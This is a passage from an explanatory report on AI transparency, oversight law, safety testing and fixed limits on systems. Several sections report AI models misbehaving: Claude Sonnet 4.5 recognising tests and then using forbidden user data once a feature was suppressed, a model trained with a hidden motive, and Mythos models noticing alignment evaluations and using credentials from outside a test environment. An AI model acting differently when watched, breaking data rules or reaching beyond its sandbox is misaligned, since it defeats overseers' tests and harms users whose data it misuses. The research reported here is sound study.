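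Anthropic used such methods to decide how far to trust its safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model behaved well in scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, but it often wrote that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real use. The researchers found a feature for "fake or suspicious content" that had become more active in these scenarios over the course of training, so they suppressed it and ran the tests again. In one scenario, the unaltered model refused to train a program on real users' data marked "DO NOT USE", but with the feature suppressed it used the data and wrote that it was violating the policy.

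The audit therefore showed that the original tests made the model look somewhat better than it was. It also gave Anthropic some reassurance, because even with such features suppressed, the model misbehaved no more often than its earlier models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic included both findings in the assessment it published at release, which judged the model very likely one of the most trustworthy available and called for more realistic tests. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it acknowledges that the features explained only a small part of why the model behaved well in one trial and badly in another.

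In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda cites the case as one reason his team shifted from pursuing complete understanding to working on methods that help with specific safety problems.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for describing a model's activations in ordinary English. One copy of the model turns an activation into text, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The method helped researchers find the training data that had caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to answer some English questions in other languages, a fault that no reasoning trace had explained.

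### What internal readings miss

These descriptions can be false. Anthropic reports that they sometimes include details that were not in the conversation, such as a phrase about a white jacket. A reader can check such details against the conversation, but cannot check claims about the model's internal reasoning this way. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm them by other means. In a test on a model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive, an automated investigator using this method identified the motive in only 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without it.

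*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) uses internal activity more narrowly, to detect when a trace is unfaithful. Its detector outperformed earlier ones on two benchmarks, but the paper describes the output as a diagnostic aid, not as the truth about what the model did.

Features have proved less consistent and less specific than researchers first hoped. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a 2026 survey for general readers, recounts that different teams produced different maps of the same model, and that a feature labelled "God" might also respond to text that was merely awe-inspiring or had no obvious connection. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire was more optimistic in October 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, he estimated from preliminary checks that about 90% of the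 units he examined in one language model have a single main function. Several specialists thought this was useful but less of a breakthrough than the public reaction suggested. Knowing what each unit does would make it easier to trace a decision, but researchers would still have to do the tracing.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether internal readings show what would change a decision, a standard that the two lenders' SHAP scores failed. They first collected examples of odd model behaviour from ordinary use. In one example, a short piece of code picked a random number from 2 to 11, but Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. The mistake came from the names of the code's two inputs, "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

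The researchers then gave another AI system the original exchange and a proposed change, and asked it to predict whether the change would alter the behaviour. Sometimes it could also use one of three tools for reading activations, including the method that produces English descriptions. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of two models, and this held when different AI systems made the predictions. All three tools had helped in earlier tests where researchers had planted an unusual behaviour in a model. For behaviour that arose naturally, the tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the effect but not the connection between them. Among changes that altered the behaviour, the English descriptions stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

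Karvonen and colleagues did not let the tools alter the model, so their result does not apply to experiments like the one on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where researchers suppressed a feature and observed the effect. Their test also does not show that the readings were false. In some cases a tool supplied useful information, but in others it missed the cause or misled the predictor.

The most dependable way to find out what would change a decision was to change something and run the system again, as LIME and SHAP do. Karvonen and colleagues had an AI agent do this, typically trying five to fifteen changes per behaviour at a cost of about one or two dollars. The agent could explain the misread code because it tried renaming the inputs. Such an experiment would not reveal a cause that no person or agent tried varying.

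## What do laws require before a machine may decide alone?

Some laws forbid an organisation to let a system decide alone unless people can challenge the result, and some also require the organisation to explain how the system reached it. Where such a law applies, oversight does not depend on whether a manager or customer wants it.

### Europe's general rule

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the example of automatically refusing an online credit application.

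Three exceptions allow a machine to decide alone: when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

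Other articles require the organisation to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. For years lawyers disagreed about what this meant. The preamble mentions a right to an explanation, but it is not binding, and the articles never use the phrase. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no such right.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since ruled on two cases about credit scores. The first concerned when a score counts as a decision, and the second concerned how much the company that produced the score must explain.

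### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a private German company, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts and supplies those scores to lenders. After a lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ, she asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

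In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU examined three conditions that must all hold for Article 22 to apply.

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, which met this condition.
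3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

SCHUFA's score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court was concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculated it.

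The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless one of the three exceptions covers it. The German court had to decide whether a national law on scoring provided such an exception, and had serious doubts that it did.

The ruling makes it harder to avoid the rule by adding a person at the end of the process. In Baum and Laux's terms, a bank clerk who must sign each refusal is a gate, but the CJEU looked instead at how far the outcome depended on the score. It did not say how much dependence is enough. The ruling plainly applies if a bank refuses 980 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores, but it is unclear whether it applies if the bank refuses 600.

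The German law on scoring shows that a rule about a model's inputs can fail to address what the model does with them. The law forbids scores based only on address data and requires companies to notify people before using their addresses. The hypothetical lender described earlier would meet the first requirement because it also counts employment and missed payments, even though its rule in effect rejects everyone in district X.

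### What a company must explain

In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. When CK asked why, the agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good.

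An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the city authorities in Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, and CK went back to court. The new court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the personal data used, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the explanation.

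The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) confirmed that people have a right to an explanation, but did not adopt the expert's list. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and easily understood form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company also cannot refuse because its system is too complicated to explain. The Court reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it.

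The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. An applicant in district X could learn that the same record would have earned a loan in any other district. But the lender could also truthfully say that a fourth year in work would have made no difference, and not mention the address. What the applicant learns depends largely on who chooses which changes to report. The Court left it to national courts to judge whether an explanation is good enough.

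The words "actually applied" mean that the law requires an explanation to be faithful to the process the company used. Dun & Bradstreet must therefore explain why its real assessment differed from the one it sent CK. The judgment does not discuss specific explanation methods, but a company that relies on LIME or SHAP might struggle to meet this standard, because these methods can give the same scores to systems that work differently.

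The Court ruled that a company cannot decide for itself what to withhold as a trade secret. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The Court found an Austrian rule incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied access whenever access would reveal a trade secret. Giving the information to an authority also lets an official compare the company's explanation with its real method, which CK could not do, but only if the authority has the staff and expertise.

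### How the AI Act ties transparency to oversight

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to how risky their use is. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, says the law is needed partly because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. This makes it hard to tell whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged, for example in hiring or in an application for public benefits. The law's high-risk category includes credit scoring, CV sorting, exam scoring and AI safety components in products such as surgical robots.

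Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough that the organisations using it, which the Act calls deployers, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks, and the arrangements for human oversight.

Article 14 concerns the people who do the overseeing. The developer must design the system so that they can

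- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions,
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much,
- interpret its output correctly,
- decide not to use it, or override its output, and
- stop it.

The first three powers depend on information, and the last two are of little use without it, because a person with a stop button provides little oversight if they don't know when to press it.

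The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Other high-risk systems may act alone under the AI Act if people can monitor them and intervene. Article 22 of the GDPR also applies when such a system makes significant decisions about individuals.

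Article 86 gives people the right to ask the deployer of a high-risk system for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the decision is based on the system's output and significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers on agentliability-eu.pages.dev, points out that this covers decisions a person made with AI's help, which Article 22 does not. A lender therefore could not avoid the duty to explain by having a clerk make the final decision.

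### What applies in December 2026

Most of these requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 13 and 14 shortly before the first of them would have taken effect. According to its preamble, technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

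| Requirement | Date |
|---|---|
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 13 and 14, for listed uses such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 |

Article 86 kept its original date because the amended timetable in Article 113 postpones only parts of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. It may still have little effect for now, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. Another provision exempts high-risk systems in use before the new dates unless their design changes significantly afterwards. On a plain reading, someone refused a loan in December 2026 would do better to rely on the GDPR.

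Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension, because the new dates do not depend on when the standards are ready. Several EU countries have also yet to appoint authorities to supervise certain AI systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

### Looser rules in Britain, reasons for refusal in America

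The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but has since loosened it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, organisations may make significant decisions automatically on almost any lawful ground for using personal data. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The old restriction now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data. A British lender can therefore automate a loan refusal without showing that this is necessary for a contract or meets another exception, which a German lender must still do.

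The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". The rules should therefore apply even if a clerk signs whatever the system recommends, although regulators and courts still have to decide what counts as meaningful.

The United States has no general federal law against automated decisions. But whether a person or a machine refuses an application for credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require the lender to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards. The reasons must be ones the lender actually used, so telling the applicant in district X that the reason was "insufficient employment history" would break the rule.

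The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency that writes these rules, applied them to algorithms in a 2022 circular. It said lenders may not use a complex model that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, so a lender must be able to check that they are accurate. In a second circular in 2023, the bureau added that lenders cannot pick the nearest reason from its sample form if the real reason is not on it.

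A circular is only guidance, and the bureau can withdraw one without changing the law. It withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it does not depend on guidance.

American credit law achieves some of the same results as the Dun & Bradstreet judgment by different means. It gives applicants no right to have a person reconsider the decision, but it covers every refusal, including those in which a clerk relied only partly on a score.

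### Human judgement over weapons

Article 22 and American credit law protect individuals from decisions about them, while the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 concerns the people who use autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off.

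The directive does not require a person to approve each target. An operator might exercise judgement by deciding where and when to activate a weapon that then selects targets itself. This works only if the operator knows in advance which mistakes to expect, as in Wood and Rebera's example of an opaque detector in such a weapon. The directive also requires realistic testing and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before use.

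Even when a person formally makes the decision, it may be hard to say who or what was responsible for a mistake. During the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Palantir's Maven, which uses AI to help the military identify targets, had helped strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI.

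Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and the cause is not established.

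If the press accounts are right, a person's approval did not protect against old information or too much faith in a machine, though the failure may have had little to do with the software if Palantir is right. Requiring a human to decide does not settle which account is correct, because it establishes who approved the strike but not what that person knew or had time to check.

### Do oversight rules assume an ability people lack?

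The legal scholar Ben Green objected more generally in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from around the world and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence suggested that people mostly cannot, and later experiments on whether people catch wrong decisions give this conclusion considerable support.

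Green also argues that a safeguard that does not work can be worse than none. A rule requiring human review lets an agency adopt a flawed algorithm it could not otherwise justify, by promising that an official will check the output. If the algorithm then harms someone, the agency can blame the official, who had little chance of preventing the harm, instead of the people who chose the algorithm.

He therefore wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that using one is appropriate at all, and to provide evidence that their planned oversight works. The public would then get to review and approve the plan. A welfare office might test its oversight by giving caseworkers past cases with known errors and measuring how many they correct. If they caught as few as the testers of Claude Code did, the office could not cite their review as a reason to use the system.

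Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a design that enables people to notice faults and intervene, but it does not require anyone to measure how often they do. It addresses overreliance only by requiring that overseers can remain aware of it, and people can be aware of a bias and still be subject to it.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, are less pessimistic. They accept that the evidence is mixed, but note cases in which operators did find a system's errors, and argue that oversight can reduce risk if the overseer meets four conditions:

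- "Causal power" means that the overseer can actually change the outcome. A stop button that does not work fails this test, as does a workplace that ignores the overseer's objections.
- "Epistemic access" means that the overseer knows enough to recognise a risk and what to do about it.
- "Self-control" means that the overseer can choose an action and carry it out, which includes being able to pay attention.
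- "Fitting intentions" means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

Explanations can help only with the second condition. A faithful account of a loan decision doesn't help a clerk who is too bored to read it or whose manager penalises every override. The four conditions also suggest what an agency should look for if its oversight fails Green's test. But they don't show that ordinary workplaces can meet all four for years at a time, so the test is still needed.

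### A human somewhere in the process

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, extend Green's objection from government policy to marketing and research. They compare using the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. A company can use the phrase to reassure people without saying what the human sees, when that person can step in, or whether they ever change anything.

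They trace part of the confusion to the history of the word "loop". In early research on remotely controlled machines, sensors sent information to a controller, which sent instructions back to the machine. A human supervisor could join this loop. A loan decision has no such circuit, since information goes in from many sources and a decision comes out. People also speak of keeping a colleague "in the loop", meaning informed but not expected to act. The phrase can therefore suggest control when the person only receives information.

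The law can encourage this vagueness. As Wilson and colleagues point out, rights under Article 22 apply only to solely automated decisions, so a company has a reason to claim that a person took part. The SCHUFA judgment has weakened that incentive, but only where the score nearly always settles the outcome. Article 86 should weaken it further once it takes practical effect, though only for high-risk uses.

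They advise asking what effect the human has and what evidence there is for that effect. This is close to Green's test, but a customer or journalist can apply it without waiting for the law to change. Their paper identifies a risk of humanwashing and an incentive for it, but does not measure how common it is.

### Can a machine's explanation do the work of legal reasons?

Another objection to laws that require explanations is that machines are not comparable to the courts and public bodies that have long had to give reasons for their decisions. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) identifies four functions of reasons and argues that much of their effect comes from influencing the human who has to give them.

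The first purpose of requiring reasons is to improve the decision. A judge who must write down reasons has to think more carefully, and may change a ruling that proves hard to justify. But a credit model produces the same score whether or not another program later explains it.

Reasons also support due process, or fair procedures, by giving people something to challenge and courts something to review. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues doubt that machine explanations can do this, because they often are not explanations in the legal sense. A list of influential factors may show what led to a refusal but not why it was justified.

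A third function is to respect human agency. Giving reasons treats the person affected as someone who deserves an answer, and the decision-maker as someone who acts for reasons. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues question whether machine-generated text can do either.

The last function is to strengthen the decision-maker's authority, because people accept decisions more readily when they hear reasons. Machine explanations do this very well, which Wasserman Rozen and colleagues consider dangerous. An explanation that makes people accept a decision without improving it or helping them challenge it mostly benefits whoever runs the system. The researchers conclude that a right to explanation could sometimes do people more harm than good.

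Due process is the strongest argument for a right to reasons. Scholars such as Kaminski and Urban link explanations to the right to contest a decision, and the CJEU relied on the same link in the Dun & Bradstreet case. CK needed to know which facts had counted against her so that she could dispute them, and an explanation can serve that purpose even if it has no effect on the agency's system.

The first function may also survive through the people behind the system. A lender that expects to be asked for reasons might choose its model more carefully, even though the expectation does not make the model itself more careful. American credit law gives the lender a reason to reject a model whose refusals it cannot explain accurately. A lender that had to give "your address" as the reason in every refusal letter in district X might also reconsider the rule before sending the first one.

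Both replies depend on the explanation being true. A false explanation would lead CK to dispute the wrong facts and would put no pressure on the lender to change the rule it actually uses. The objection is therefore strongest against laws that accept any plausible explanation, and weaker against the standard in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, provided someone checks that the explanation is true.

### Do such rules slow adoption or enable it?

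Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree (2022), in *Legal Provocations for HCI*, found that the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act treated trustworthiness mainly as a matter of managing risk. European lawmakers expected that if developers had to test their systems, document them and design them for oversight, people would have better grounds for trusting AI and would use it more. This is the same reasoning as the adoption argument, applied to legal duties rather than voluntary explanations.

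Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement gave companies more time without fixing this. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were pleased with the delay. Their relief suggests that compliance is a burden, but not that it had led them to give up any particular system.

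In surveys, many European firms name legal uncertainty as an obstacle to using AI. This could be an argument against regulation or for clearer rules. A firm unsure whether it may automate a decision might go ahead once a court explains how it can do so legally. The SCHUFA judgment settled one such question but left lenders unsure how much they may rely on a score.

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and automated scoring became standard in the same period. A duty to give reasons is therefore compatible with widespread automation. The duty may have steered lenders towards models they could explain, but nobody can say whether scoring would have spread faster without it, because there is no similar market that lacked the duty.

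No study described here isolates the effect of an oversight or explanation rule on adoption. The AI Act's new dates may eventually provide some evidence, because systems introduced after December 2027 will face requirements that don't apply to many older ones. The comparison will be imperfect, since firms have a reason to put systems into service before the deadline and then avoid changing them.

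## Could testing and fixed limits replace transparency?

Credit law requires lenders to give reasons, but doctors have often relied on treatments nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for almost a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should likewise judge opaque AI by how well it performs in careful tests.

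London thinks that explanations in medicine often deserve less confidence than trial results. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less extensive operations because their theory was that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because people who took the supplements developed more lung cancer and died more often than those who did not.

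A doctor's judgement about an individual patient is often opaque too, and it is harder to measure than a model's. If an opaque model finds more disease than the alternatives, choosing a simpler one means missing some patients, so London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Critics have applied the phrase to the opposite preference, for opaque models that are more accurate, because patients' health depends on what clinicians do with a model's output, and a less accurate model that they use well might save more lives.

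London proposed that hospitals use a system only for the specific decisions on which researchers have tested it. The tests should cover varied settings and include trials that follow new patients and compare the system with current care. Checks should continue after the system is in use.

A hospital that followed London's advice would not have used the pneumonia model for admissions, so patients with asthma would have been safe even if nobody had found the asthma rule by reading the model. But the hospital would have had no tool for admissions, whereas Caruana's team could correct their model because they could read it.

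Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion by examining the explanations themselves. They describe how current methods can mislead someone making a decision about an individual patient. Until better methods exist, they prefer thorough internal validation (on data from the same source as the training data) and external validation (on data from elsewhere), and they caution against requiring explainability for clinical use. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports Ghassemi's further worry that people find explainable AI more trustworthy even when it is less accurate.

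### Are machines held to a higher standard than people?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics of opaque AI overestimate how transparent people are. A loan officer who gives a reason for refusing an applicant may have been swayed by a first impression of the applicant's clothes or grooming. People are often wrong about their own motives and good at inventing reasons afterwards. Nobody asks the officer to explain what happened in their brain, and Zerilli and colleagues think demanding a neural network's internal workings is equally unhelpful.

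They do support a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but they dispute the form the explanation should take. They want explanations like the ones people give each other, which describe a decision in terms of beliefs and goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of making sense of behaviour the "intentional stance".

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates their case as an argument with two premises, and rejects it:

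1. Opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken.

The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true. If loan officers and models are equally opaque, perhaps lenders should demand more of both. The conclusion also seems to go further than Zerilli and colleagues would, since they support a right to explanation.

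Explanations in terms of beliefs and goals can miss important patterns. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) gives the example of a hiring committee that marks down applicants with foreign-sounding names without realising it. Its members would sincerely explain their decisions by citing experience and references, and only a comparison of similar applications would reveal the bias.

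Günther and Kasirzadeh argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that some situations justify a higher standard for algorithms. One possible reason is scale. A prejudiced loan officer affects only the applicants they handle, while a fault in a lender's model affects everyone who applies. A model is also easier to examine. A tester can give it the same application twice with one detail changed, but an officer might remember the first one.

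### A million and a half rides in a month

Driverless taxis are the clearest case of people trusting a machine with dangerous decisions mainly because of its record. Waymo's cars carry paying passengers without a human driver. The passengers do not review the car's decisions, and few could understand how its software makes them.

Waymo has more than 4,000 vehicles in 15 US cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, and Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports over 500,000 paid rides a week. In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, according to state data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports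 that tens of thousands of people had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa before the service opened there.

Waymo publishes its crash rates for five areas where its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
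| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

These figures imply about three serious crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. They count every crash involving a Waymo vehicle, whoever was at fault. The human benchmark comes from police records for similar roads, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. For injury crashes, it also adjusts for the roughly one in three that human drivers never report.

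Waymo chose these methods, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, describes one in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's own. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample there was small.

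Critics quoted by Infobae object that the average human drives an older car and may be distracted, so the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. This is a fair objection to the claim that Waymo's software drives better than an alert person in a new car, but it matters less to a city deciding whether to allow the taxis, because they would replace ordinary drivers in ordinary cars. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that summary figures can hide unusual failures and traffic jams.

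Opacity has evidently not stopped people from riding in these cars. The ride numbers do not show that the safety record persuaded them, since passengers may care more about price or convenience. Some large cities remain reluctant despite the safety record, and their officials cite traffic disruption and the loss of driving jobs, which an explanation of the software would not address.

A company must also disclose its record before others can rely on it. US companies must report crashes but not how many miles their cars drive, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates. IIHS president David Harkey says the present system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion. The study *Rise of the machines* required researchers to sort the crash reports by hand, a method its abstract calls unsustainable as the fleets grow.

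In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of an association of state highway safety offices complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. If the alternative is a human driver, a driverless car's safety record should be judged by whether it is better than the human's.

### What can a clean record prove?

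Suppose a system has run n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of a clean run satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. This may still be too high for a system that acts often. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a filter that makes a million decisions a day would get a thousand wrong. A single failure during the tests raises the upper bound to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials.

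The same rule applies to crashes per mile, and it shows how much evidence a clean record in one city provides. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, so its charts show a 100% reduction in each city.

| City | Million miles without a serious crash | Highest plausible rate per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
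| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

By this measure, the cars are clearly safer than human drivers in Los Angeles and probably safer in Austin. The Atlanta record alone cannot rule out that they are worse, because cars that crashed as often as human drivers would have about a 15% chance of covering the same distance without a serious crash. The strong results elsewhere make it unlikely that they are worse, but only if driving in Atlanta is similar enough for those results to apply.

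Fatal crashes are rare, and Clubic notes that Waymo has not yet driven far enough to assess them separately from other serious crashes. If human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it does better, or about 470 million miles if it had one. Some fatal crashes will also reveal little about the software. *Data*, a June 2026 news report on Waymo in Phoenix, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road, and died after being hit by another car.

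The bound assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases the system will meet. Three thousand versions of almost the same question may amount to only a few independent trials. If a lender tests its model on 3,000 applicants who all live outside district X, the result gives no bound for people inside it. Thirty cases from the district without a failure would bound the failure rate there only at about 10%. Attackers also look for inputs that make a system fail, and random trials may never include those inputs.

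Language models may also recognise when they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, then 3,000 trials without a failure put an upper bound only on its failure rate in those conditions, and the rate in ordinary use could be much higher.

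A model's suspicion that it is being tested makes the results harder to interpret, although it does not prove that the model would behave differently elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges this difficulty, according to a November 2026 Help Net Security report on the model. Developers can make tests more realistic or collect evidence from actual use. Waymo's figures avoid the problem because they cover only miles driven on public roads. Developers can also suppress a model's suspicion, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but testing then depends on some knowledge of the model's internal workings.

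### Limits that need no explanation of the model

An organisation can also restrict what a system can do, most simply by withholding permissions. A coding agent without the password to a live database cannot log in and delete it, whether it misunderstood an instruction or ignored one. Replit set this kind of limit when it separated its databases.

Blocking certain actions is more flexible than withholding access. Software can stop any command that deletes more than a hundred files, for example, and let the rest through. Some blocks use a second model to judge whether an action is dangerous, but that model can be wrong. Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Withholding a password avoids this kind of error, though an agent may find another way in. Help Net Security reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately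 weakened test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

Stopping is not always safe, so some checks replace a dangerous action with a safer one. Suppose an opaque model controls an insulin pump and a separate check reviews its doses. Too much insulin can cause a dangerous fall in blood glucose, but too little is also harmful.

1. The patient's glucose is 10 units, and it must not fall below 4.
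2. One dose unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by at most 3.
3. The largest safe dose is therefore (10 − 4)/3 = 2.
4. The model requests 5, and the check delivers 2.

The check can work without an explanation of why the model recommended 5, but it needs correct facts about the patient. If exercise has made the patient more sensitive to insulin, so that each dose unit lowers glucose by 4, the permitted dose will bring it down to 2. The check must also account for earlier insulin that is still working, because two doses that are safe separately may be dangerous together.

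Fixed limits work well when someone can describe the harm in advance. "Treat applicants fairly" is harder to program than "never let glucose fall below 4" because it is an incomplete requirement of the kind Doshi-Velez and Kim described. Removing the address from the loan application would stop the model from using it directly, but the model could still infer the district from an employer or a school.

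### When should a system hand over a case?

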